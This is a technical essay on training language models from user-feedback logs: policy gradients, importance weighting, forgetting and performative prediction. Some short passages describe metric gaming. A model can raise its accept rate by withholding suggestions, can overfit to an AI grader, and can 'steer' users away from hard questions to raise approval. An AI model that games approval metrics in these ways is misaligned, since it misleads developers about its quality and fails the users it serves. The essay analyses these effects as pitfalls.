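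Unlike a baseline, the −0.25 changes what the model learns, because it applies only to suggestions that users see. A baseline of 0.25 would also lower the reward for silence, leaving the average gradient the same. If the rewards were 1 for acceptance and 0 for everything else, any suggestion with some chance of acceptance would have a higher expected reward than silence, and the model would learn to interrupt constantly. Filtered fine-tuning on accepted suggestions has a similar problem. Users can't accept a suggestion that the editor never showed, so silence never becomes a target. Tencent's Echo avoided this by adding empty targets to its training data.

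The formula requires an average over the current model's suggestions, so Tab's log is out of date as soon as Cursor updates the model. Cursor therefore deploys the new version and collects new data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. If Tab's 400 million daily requests are spread evenly, programmers send 25 to 33 million in that time. Few companies have enough traffic to discard logs this quickly. Even with fresh data, Cursor found the objective for its larger Composer model noisy enough to need large batches.

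The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's work, notes that a model can raise its accept rate just by withholding its weakest suggestions. But if the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab could then have removed many unwanted suggestions while losing few useful ones. Cursor didn't publish enough about the comparison to show how much of the change came from the policy gradient rather than other differences between the models.

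RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this approach with an open-source editor extension. The extension counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes another edit. Because each request had only one response and one reaction, the RLinf team replaced GRPO with a method that limits the size of each update. They didn't have enough users to test it, so a language model graded the completions from 0 to 10. The average grade of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Since the smaller model was trained to score well with an AI grader, the result is weak evidence of how programmers would react.

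### The distribution of code states

Cursor's formula averages over both the suggestions and the states of the code in which the model makes them. In ZenML's notation it is

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) R(s, a)],

where s is the state of the code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. The states come from real requests and the actions from the current model. The quantity behind this gradient is

J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) R(s, a),

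where d(s) is the share of requests that come from state s. The formula differentiates π but treats d as fixed.

This isn't quite true of a code editor, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code in the next request. If Tab suggests a clumsy function and the programmer accepts it, the model may later have to complete code that depends on that function. A fresh log will include those later requests, but the formula has no term connecting them to the original suggestion. Cursor's production reward may cover some short-range effects, since it accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the file to show more. Cursor hasn't published the full reward.

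Lambert's derivation for language models also drops the distribution of starting prompts from the gradient, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the parameters. This is true by construction when the developer draws prompts from a fixed dataset, but it is an assumption when the prompts come from users of a deployed model.

Fresh logs don't fix the omission. Suppose updates have lowered the two-style model's p to 0.15. Once the request mix settles, only 56% of requests are easy, and users approve 68% of A answers and 58% of B answers. The new log reflects this harder mix, but A's approval rate is still ten points higher, so the next update lowers p again.

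### Learning from the user's next message

Chat users have no Tab key to accept a reply with, so *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives rewards for an AI agent called OpenClaw from the user's next message. A judge model reads the reply and that message, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. For example, a repeated request would usually count against the reply, while "that worked" would count in its favour.

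If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. As in SLIFT, training then moves the model towards the token probabilities it would have had with the hint in its prompt. These corrections provide information about individual tokens, but users don't often write them. Nearly every message gives some evidence of approval or disapproval, so the full method combines both signals. Users can keep talking to the agent while it trains.

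Wang and colleagues tested this on three users simulated by a language model: a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the agent as adapted once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared a model, adapting took an average of 10.3 sessions with rewards and hints together, 14.1 with rewards alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Two systems that store notes about the user instead of changing the model took 14.5 and 14.9.

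When each user had a separate model, the combined method lost its advantage over stored notes. It took 15.0 sessions, and both memory systems took 15.1. The preferences were also simple style preferences, which are much easier to infer than whether a difficult answer was correct. Because the opening message of each session was fixed in advance, the measure couldn't show whether the agent's earlier replies affected what users asked it to do. Within a session, the next message is again used only as evidence about the reply before it.

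### Forgetting under supervised and on-policy training

An update can also affect abilities that developers weren't trying to change. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured the change in their average accuracy on others, including mathematics and safety tests. Their supervised training used correct answers from a larger model, while the policy-gradient methods sampled answers from the model in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under every method. Its average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 38.5 percentage points with supervised training, but did not fall with REINFORCE or GRPO.

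Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether negative rewards or GRPO's baseline protect a model's old abilities by comparing four methods on science questions. Two methods learned from the model's current outputs and two learned offline. In each pair, one method used failures and the other didn't. Both on-policy methods forgot less than both offline ones, so using failures wasn't the deciding factor. The simpler on-policy method gave correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, which amounts to fine-tuning on the model's correct answers while constantly generating new ones.

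Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model. In a small image-recognition experiment, they trained a network to identify whether a digit was odd or even by accepting any label of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct label for a 4. Policy gradients let the network keep the correct labels it already favoured, while supervised training pushed it towards arbitrarily chosen correct ones. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96), although the fit was looser for language models (R² = 0.71). When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing preferences, the network forgot less with supervised training than with policy gradients. Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

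The most relevant result for a developer with a deployment log comes from Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers. Answers collected once, before training, still led to severe forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none. This suggests that filtered fine-tuning can keep much of the benefit of on-policy training if the developer renews the log often enough.

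But the settings of the supervised runs may have caused some of the forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the MMLU experiment and changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). Both sets of results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Training method | Change on MMLU | Average change on other tasks |
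|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Supervised | +11.1 | −38.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | REINFORCE | +8.6 | +0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Supervised, higher learning rate and batch size | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Supervised, lower learning rate and batch size | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Joshi and colleagues | GRPO | +12.0 | −1.2 |

With gentler settings, supervised training learned as much as GRPO and forgot nothing, even though all its examples came from another model. On-policy data therefore can't be necessary to avoid forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when fine-tuning a model on its own answers, but the model fell short on the new task even with more training.

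On-policy training still seems to have an advantage in harder cases. On MMLU, tuned supervised training of a smaller Llama model gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 8.7 and lost 0.1. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, comparing supervised training with an on-policy method in which the model sees a worked answer and uses it to teach itself on its own outputs. The supervised model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, and the on-policy one gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but models trained with it could still forget badly if the researchers chose settings only for performance on the new task. They recommend testing old abilities whenever a developer chooses settings, which needn't take many tests. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics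 and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as the full set of nine.

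## Importance weights for logs from an older model

Few developers can replace a log every two hours, as Cursor does with Tab. Most take many training steps on one log or keep using records from retired versions of the model. The policy gradient is then averaged over the old model's outputs, but the formula requires outputs from the current model. Importance weights correct this mismatch by giving a record more weight if the current model is more likely than the old one to produce that output, and less weight if it is less likely.

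### Deriving the weighted gradient

The derivation starts from the expected reward on a request x and multiplies and divides each term by the logging policy's probability:

J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) = Σ_y μ(y|x) · [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] · r(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's outputs, so the developer can estimate it from the log. Write w for the importance weight π/μ. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇w = w ∇log π, which gives

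∇J = E_{y∼μ} [ w r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

If π and μ are the same model, every weight is 1 and this is the ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose that several training steps on the two-style log have lowered p, the probability of a B answer, from 0.2 to 0.1. A B record now has a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and an A record has a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The scores on the logit have also changed, to 0.9 for B and −0.1 for A. With 118 approved B records and 552 approved A records, the total push is

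118 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 552 × 1.125 × 0.1 = −9,

or −0.009 per record. This matches the true slope on the logged requests, −0.10 × 0.1 × 0.9. The same weights predict the new model's approval rate: (118 × 0.5 + 552 × 1.125)/1,000 = 68%, up from 67%. Without weights, the push would be 118 × 0.9 − 552 × 0.1 = +51, which raises B again, towards the 17.6% at which filtered fine-tuning settles.

These estimates are right on average only if the developer knows μ(y|x) for every record and the logging policy gave nonzero probability to every output that the current model might produce. The requests must also come from the same distribution as before, so the 68% estimate depends on 58% of them still being easy.

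The last condition can fail even if nobody's requests change, because many services let users pick the model. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) point out that whatever leads a user to choose a model may also affect how that user judges the output. People with harder problems might choose the newer model and also be harder to please. Jin and Syrgkanis show that a developer can still compare models by overriding users' choices at random in a small experiment and running the candidate models on stored requests. The large log then only makes the comparison more precise.

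### Uneven weights and long outputs

Weights that are right on average can still be very noisy. One measure of this noise is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of fresh records that would give an equally precise estimate. At p = 0.1, the 1,000 records in the two-style log have an effective sample size of 941. If training had instead raised p to 0.9, B records would have a weight of 4.5 and A records a weight of 0.125, and the effective sample size would be only 246. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), which applies these methods to choosing exercises for students, also reports that the effective sample size drops when the new policy is far from the old one.

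The problem is much worse for text, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. For a 1,000-token answer, the typical product is about 0.007, but the average is still 1 because a few answers have enormous weights. The average squared weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, so the developer would need roughly 21,000 old records to match one fresh record. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, note that the variance of the product can grow exponentially with length. When the variance is this high, a handful of records determine each training update.

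Most policy-gradient methods for language models avoid the product by weighting each token's score by that token's own ratio. In the example above, every weight would be 0.9 or 1.1. But these weights are biased because they correct only for how likely the current model is to choose the token, not for how likely it is to have written the preceding text or to finish the answer in the same way.

Token-level weights can also be erratic. Lambert explains that in long answers, or in large models that use only part of their network for each token, one token with a large ratio can dominate an update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore gives every token in an answer the same weight, the geometric mean of all the token ratios. If the ratios in a 1,000-token answer multiply to 21,000, each token gets a weight of about 1.01. The weight then applies to the whole answer, as the reward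 does when a user approves or rejects it, and developers can use one limit for answers of different lengths.

The geometric mean is stable partly because it removes most of the correction. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies both the geometric mean and the token ratio as biased, and proposes a cumulative version of the token ratio that is unbiased like the full product but less noisy. *HISPO* (2026) computes weights for segments of the answer, because one weight per answer treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *GEPO* (2025) smooths the weights by averaging the old model's probabilities over a group of answers to the same request, but a deployment log seldom has more than one answer per request. Some papers still use the full product. For example, *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses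 it to weight a supervised loss.

Bai and colleagues compared token-level weights, the geometric mean and no weights by training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, using answers up to 16 model versions old. Accuracy on test problems held up with token-level weights but fell substantially with both alternatives. All three runs also included a penalty on moving away from a recent copy of the model. The penalty applied to each token counts the change in that token's probability and the changes in the probabilities of later tokens. They prove that, in an idealised setting, this penalty corrects an important part of the bias from token-level weights. Individual updates may still point in a slightly wrong direction, but the updates stop changing the model only when it best balances reward against the penalty, even if the log mixes answers from several old versions. The proof requires the logged probability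 of each token.

### Capping the weights

The developer can also limit noise by capping the weights, replacing any weight above some maximum with that maximum so that no single record can dominate. The resulting bias depends on which records reach the cap. On the two-style log, a cap of 2 changes nothing, because an A record's weight never exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25. A cap of 1 lowers A's weight at p = 0.1 from 1.125 to 1, and the predicted approval rate falls from 68% to 61%. The gradient shrinks from −0.009 to −0.002, and if training continues on this log, p stops falling at 6.4% instead of reaching zero.

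Capping also doesn't guarantee stable training. Bai and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on answers from a copy of the model that they replaced only once every 64 updates. With either plain token-level weights or CISPO, which caps them, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models made good progress at first, then lost much of their accuracy. Training didn't collapse at any size with GRPO or with the team's own method, Proximal KL. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy on its training problems after about 200 updates with Proximal KL and about 640 with GRPO.

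GRPO also uses the ratio for clipping. As in PSFT, clipping drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction the update favours. A token with a capped weight can still move the model further in that direction. Clipping therefore keeps the model closer to the old one, but the model learns less from logs produced by a model already far from the current one.

### Logs without exploration

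The importance weight is undefined for an output that the logging policy could never have produced. Commercial translation systems usually show only the most probable translation, because the others might be worse. A chat service that always picks the most likely token produces the same kind of log, in which each logged output had probability 1 and every alternative 0.

Suppose a service had answered the same 1,000 requests only in style A and users had approved 690 answers. For a model that uses style B with probability p = 0.1, each record has a weight of 0.9, and the predicted approval rate is 62.1% instead of 68%. The missing 5.9 points are approvals of B answers, which are absent from this log. Since the estimate is highest at p = 0, training on it would teach the model to stop using style B even if users preferred it.

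*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves a general version of this result. If all the rewards are above zero, the weighted estimate is highest when the model gives probability 1 to every logged output, whether the translation is excellent or barely acceptable. This can happen even if the old system randomised, because a finite log may contain only one output for each request.

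One remedy is a reweighted estimator, which divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. On the log with only A answers, it gives 69% for every value of p, which removes the false push against B, although the log still has no information about B. Reweighting also makes estimates from ordinary logs less noisy. If the two-style log contained 190 B records instead of 200, with the same approval rates, the plain estimate at p = 0.1 would be 68.5% and the reweighted one 68.1%. The reweighted estimator has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

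Training on a reweighted estimate can still make the model worse. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler show that the estimate is at its maximum if the model gives some probability to at least one output with the highest reward in the log and none to any logged output with a lower reward. Training can therefore move probability from the lower-reward outputs to outputs that are worse than anything in the log.

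The developer can address this with a control variate, a quantity that varies along with the noisy rewards and whose average can be calculated. Here it comes from a reward model r̂, trained on the log to predict the reward of any output. The estimate is the weighted average of r − c r̂ over the log, plus c times the average of r̂ over the current model's outputs, with c chosen to minimise noise. The estimate now also includes outputs that the old system never showed, but its accuracy on them depends on how well the reward model scores them.

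*Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) tested these remedies on two translation systems trained on general text. Each system translated sentences from a new domain, either TED talks or news, and logged its single best translation. No users took part, and the reward was the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. The table shows scores on test sentences from the new domain.

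| Training | German to English, TED talks | French to English, news |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the log | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighting only | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Reweighting and reward model, c = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| Reweighting and reward model, best c | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on human translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, the best method gained about 70% as much as a system that had access to the human translations. The same method did hardly better with logs of randomly sampled translations, gaining 2.09. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that variety in the sentences served as a substitute for exploration. The same German phrase gets different English translations in different contexts, so the log contains alternatives even though the system never randomised. The two-style model wouldn't benefit from this, because a log with only A answers has no B answer in any context.

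The same methods were much worse at predicting how good a new system would be. To test this, Lawrence and colleagues logged 10,000 randomly sampled translations and estimated the BLEU score of the system tuned on human translations. On news, the reweighted estimate was 7.8 points too low, and the best estimate with a reward model was about 1 point too high. On TED talks, every estimate was at least 4 points too high. Most of these errors are larger than the gains from training, so a developer shouldn't approve a new version based only on such an estimate.

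It is better to randomise while the system is running, and the random choice can be limited to promising outputs. In a simulation from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing at random among the ten most promising options gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as choosing uniformly among all options gave from 100,000.

### Missing logging probabilities

If the log doesn't contain the old model's probabilities, the developer can estimate them, but small errors compound over a long answer. An estimate that is 1% too low for every token makes the weight of a 1,000-token answer more than 20,000 times too large.

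*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for which no probabilities are available. Its method, SDPO, works much like SLIFT. It trains the model to match the token probabilities it produces when given the user's next message. An unbiased update would require answers from the current model or the old models' probabilities. SDPO uses the logged answers without weights, so its update is biased. The researchers tried estimating the missing probabilities with a model fine-tuned on the logged answers, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

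SDPO may tolerate missing importance weights better than most methods because, at each position, it compares two distributions that both come from the current model. It therefore never treats the logged token as a sample from the current model. The mismatch between models affects only the preceding text, which an older model wrote. Li and colleagues accept the same mismatch in SLIFT.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that contained signs of user feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With a random sample of 14,000 conversations, the scores were 50.7 and 84.5, and performance on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-4B directly on the logged answers lowered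 its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while using SDPO instead raised it to 46.1. Part of that drop was probably due to the quality of the answers, since some came from models weaker than the one being trained.

Unweighted logs are suitable for only some methods. SDPO doesn't need the old model's output probabilities because its training signal comes from the user's message and the current model. But a developer who has only a thumbs-up for each answer needs those probabilities to tell whether an output has many approvals because users like it or because the old model gave it often.

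### Negative examples

Rewards below zero create a different problem, because on a fixed log the push against a failed output doesn't shrink as the model becomes less likely to produce it. With a baseline of 0.67 and no importance weights, the push on the two-style model's logit stays at −0.016 per record however rare B becomes. Importance weights prevent this because a failed output's weight approaches zero as its probability does.

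*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) used weights only for this purpose. Its system played a game in which it wrote instructions for a person moving through a 3D world to collect cards. An instruction became a positive example if the player's path matched the plan and the player judged the instruction correct and grammatical, and a negative example if the player rejected it. If the player approved the instruction but took a different path, it became a positive example of how to describe the path they took.

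After each round, Kojima and colleagues retrained the model on all the data so far. Positive examples had a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, and negative examples had a weight of π/μ, where μ was the version that wrote the instruction. They didn't use π/μ for positive examples because whole sentences have tiny probabilities, so a modest increase in a good sentence's probability could produce a huge weight. Training on negative examples without weights gave a largely unusable system, so they didn't deploy it for comparison.

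Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of tasks that players completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. The original model still managed only 45.1% when the researchers redeployed it in the last round, so the gain didn't come simply from players getting better at the game. Training the original model for as many steps as the final one, but without the new data, brought it to 49.6%.

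The instructions also became shorter, and the system's vocabulary shrank. Among 100 faulty instructions sampled from each round (ones that players rejected or didn't carry out as planned), the number missing necessary details rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last. Faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8% of the total over the same period, so the share of all instructions with this fault rose only from about 5.5% to 7%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the growing share of the system's own sentences in the training data reinforced its word choices. Players may also have made up for missing details by exploring, so vague instructions still earned positive labels. Vocabulary shrank faster in a version trained only on positive examples. Importance weights couldn't have prevented either effect, because they correct for which model wrote a sentence, not for what the player had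 to do to make it work.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* uses almost the same rule for language models. Its method, TOPR, also gives positive examples a weight of 1, but caps the weights of negative examples at 1. With full weights, the model would be slow to learn a good answer that it rarely gives, because the weight of that answer would be close to zero. The paper's main experiments train Llama 3 8B on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. Training without weights went well at first but then collapsed, and eventually most solutions had no readable answer. PPO, whose clipping GRPO adopted, made little progress because most examples soon moved outside the clipping range.

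Uncapped weights performed as well as TOPR in the default setting, although the updates they produced kept growing. A separate limit on the size of each update reduced the effect of this growth, as did the fairly low share of failures in the data, about a third. When the researchers loosened that limit and raised the share of failures to 60%, training with uncapped weights increased the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

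The choice of training examples also affected TOPR's results. TOPR worked best when only about 10% to 20% of the effective training data was positive. Over several rounds, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the data with failures raised accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. Both figures are for TOPR, so the difference comes from the selection rather than the weights.

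To make a comparison on the two-style log, suppose approved answers have a reward of 1 and all others −1. The table gives the gradient once p has fallen to 0.1, and the share of B answers at which training on the fixed log would stop.

| Update | Weight on successes | Weight on failures | Gradient at p = 0.1 | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | +0.051 | 17.6% |
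| No weights | 1 | 1 | +0.002 | 10.6% |
| Full weights | π/μ | π/μ | −0.018 | 0% |
| Weights capped at 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | −0.014 | 0% |
| Kojima and colleagues | 1 | π/μ | +0.042 | 15.6% |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | +0.039 | 15.3% |

Kojima and colleagues' method and TOPR both keep the model close to the log, because they train on successes without importance weights and the model still learns to imitate the mix of approved outputs. Moving further from the log requires new data, which both studies collected between rounds. The cap of 1 stopped training at 6.4% with rewards of 1 and 0 but no longer does, so the bias it causes depends on where the developer sets the zero point of the reward.

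### When a developer can drop the weights

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the ratio's two functions in GRPO, weighting and clipping. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch of answers. Removing only the weights hardly affected stability and made learning slightly worse, but removing only the clipping made training unstable. Results were similar for several variants of GRPO, although one variant stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps of the test.

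Fresh data didn't guarantee stability either. With one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping never takes effect, and GRPO eventually collapsed. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, LGPO, skips any answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86 under the current model. It stayed stable, matched GRPO on maths tests and cut training time by about 18%. LGPO would suit many deployment logs because it doesn't use the old model's probabilities, but the researchers tested it with at most four updates per batch and not on old logs.

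Dropping the weights is harder to justify as the log ages. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) varied the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16, and every algorithm's accuracy fell as the number rose. Even with 16 updates, the paper's test accepted 80% to 95% of tokens as if the current model had sampled them, so most of the mismatch is in a minority of tokens. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with answers up to 16 versions old, removing the weights was clearly harmful.

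In the two-style log, unweighted updates are safe for only a few steps, and they go wrong sooner without a baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.67, the unweighted gradient is −0.016 at every p. This is close to the true gradient of −0.015 at p = 0.19, but nearly twice the true gradient of −0.009 at p = 0.1. Without the baseline, the unweighted gradient has already shrunk to −0.009 at p = 0.19, and it changes sign at p = 0.176.

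Dropping the weights is therefore defensible for a few updates on a recent log, provided that the developer keeps a baseline and limits how far the model can move. It is also defensible in filtered fine-tuning if the developer is willing to keep the new model near the old one until the next log arrives. It isn't defensible for predicting the new model's approval rate, because the unweighted average reward in the two-style log is 67% whatever the value of p.

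## Which effects of an output each gradient includes

The importance-weighted estimate from the two-style log is 68% approval if training lowers p, the share of B answers, from 0.2 to 0.1. If the developer deploys this model, approval in the first round matches the estimate, because users' requests still depend on the old model's answers and 58% of them are easy. From the second round on, requests depend on the new model's answers. B answers are now rarer, so only 54% of requests are easy, and users approve 67% of A answers and 57% of B answers. Overall approval settles at 66%, one point lower than before the update.

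The same thing happens with another update that removes B altogether. Approval rises from 66% to 67% for one round, then settles at 65%. Both updates look like improvements when the developer first measures them but leave the service worse.

The settled approval rate has a simple formula. Users approve 40% of A answers to hard requests, an easy request adds 50 points, and a B answer subtracts 10. The share of easy requests settles at 0.5 + 0.4p, so

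approval = 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.4p) − 0.1p = 0.65 + 0.1p.

The slope in p is +0.1, while the policy gradient uses −0.1. The policy gradient's value is correct for a fixed mix of requests, but B's advantage comes from changing the mix.

### Five routes from an output to its effects

An output can affect a deployed system and its later data in at least five ways:

- The user's reaction sets the reward on the output's own record.
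- The output can affect whether the developer keeps that record for training.
- It can change what the same user asks next, or whether that user comes back.
- It can change what other people ask or write, for example if the user publishes it or recommends the service to a friend.
- If its record is used in training, it changes the next model's parameters, and so that model's outputs.

Effects on other people are easy to overlook because those people may not appear in the log. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's effects on its sample, such as an app's existing users, from its effects on the population of all potential users. The two can differ, so current users' reactions may poorly predict those of new users. A model can also change the mix of requests without changing anyone's behaviour. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*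 (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which each deployment alters only the proportions of two groups of users. This would happen to a chat service if people with hard questions stopped using it.

A gradient includes one of these routes if its formula accounts for how a small parameter change alters the result through that route. Computing the gradient on data that the route has already affected isn't enough, which is why fresh logs don't stop the policy gradient from lowering p.

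### The full derivative

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, represent this with a distribution map, which assigns to each set of parameters θ the distribution of data that follows from deploying that model. Write p_θ(z) for the probability of a data point z under this distribution, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on it. The expected loss after deployment is

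L(θ) = Σ_z p_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ).

The parameters appear twice, because they determine both how the model does on each data point and which data points arrive. The product rule therefore gives two sums:

∇L = Σ_z p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ_z ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z).

Replacing ∇p_θ with p_θ ∇log p_θ, as in the derivation of the policy gradient, turns both into averages over the current data:

∇L = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)].

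The average of ∇ℓ is the ordinary training gradient on current data. The other average, the data-response term, is the part of the derivative that comes from the model's effect on later data. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) derives this split and notes that the data-response term has the same form as REINFORCE, a loss multiplied by a score function.

REINFORCE and the data-response term look similar, but they use the scores of different distributions. REINFORCE uses the score of the model's own output, ∇log π(y|x), which the developer can calculate exactly. The data-response term uses ∇log p_θ(z), which measures how a parameter change affects the probability that the world produces a given data point. The developer can't calculate this second score from the network alone.

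The formula applies to the two-style model if z is a request and the approval rate on that request replaces the loss. The gradient on current data is then the policy gradient, −0.10. The data-response term uses the score of each request. The share of easy requests rises by 0.4 per unit of p, so the score is 0.4/0.58 for an easy request and −0.4/0.42 for a hard one.

| Part of the record | Score with respect to p | What determines the score |
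|---|---|---|
| B answer | +5 | The model's probabilities |
| A answer | −1.25 | The model's probabilities |
| Easy request | +0.69 | How users respond to B answers |
| Hard request | −0.95 | How users respond to B answers |

At p = 0.2, users approve 88% of answers to easy requests and 38% of answers to hard ones. The data-response term is therefore

0.58 × 0.88 × 0.69 − 0.42 × 0.38 × 0.95 = +0.20.

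Adding the −0.10 gives +0.10, the slope of the settled approval rate. The four-field log contains every number in this calculation except the 0.4 used to compute the request scores.

The data-response term can change the model in ways the developer wouldn't want. With cross-entropy on all records, the targets include the model's own outputs. The gradient on current data is zero, as before, but the average loss equals the entropy of the model's answers, which falls as they become more predictable. Including the effect on later data would therefore push p from 0.2 to zero, even if users preferred B.

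*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways of reducing loss, called learning and steering. A model learns when it does better under current conditions, and it steers when it moves the data towards conditions in which its loss is lower. In the two-style example, steering means giving users B answers so that they return with easier requests. This is good if B answers solve the hard part of a user's problem and bad if they only discourage users from asking hard questions, but the approval rate would be the same in both cases.

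### Stable and optimal points

If developers keep retraining on current data, where does the process end? Perdomo and colleagues define two points that ordinary supervised learning doesn't need to distinguish. A stable point is a model that is best for the data it induces once those data are held fixed:

θ_S minimises E_{z∼D(θ_S)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ,

where D(θ_S) is the data distribution that follows from deploying θ_S. An optimal point is a model that is best when its effect on the data is counted:

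θ_O minimises E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ.

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss after deployment, but retraining may move away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast that influences a coin toss. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it makes the coin predictable enough to lower the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

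In the two-style example, the gap is as large as possible. A beats B by ten points on every fixed mix of requests, so policy-gradient training ends at p = 0, where approval is 65%. The optimum is p = 1, where 90% of requests are easy and approval is 75%. A developer who started at p = 1 and tried a few A answers would find that users liked them better, and would train the model away from the optimum.

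Cross-entropy training has different stable points. If the developer trains on every record, all values of p are stable, because the log reproduces the model's existing mix of answers. If the developer trains only on approved records, p = 0 and p = 1 are both stable, because the log then contains only one style. From any mixture, repeated rounds move p towards 0. Starting at 20%, B's share falls to 17.6% after one round and 15.4% after two.

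Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Strong convexity also limits the distance between stable and optimal points in proportion to the strength of the data's response, so a stable point can be good enough when that response is weak. Approval in the two-style example is linear in p, so it isn't strongly convex and these results don't apply. They also don't apply directly to the parameters of large neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

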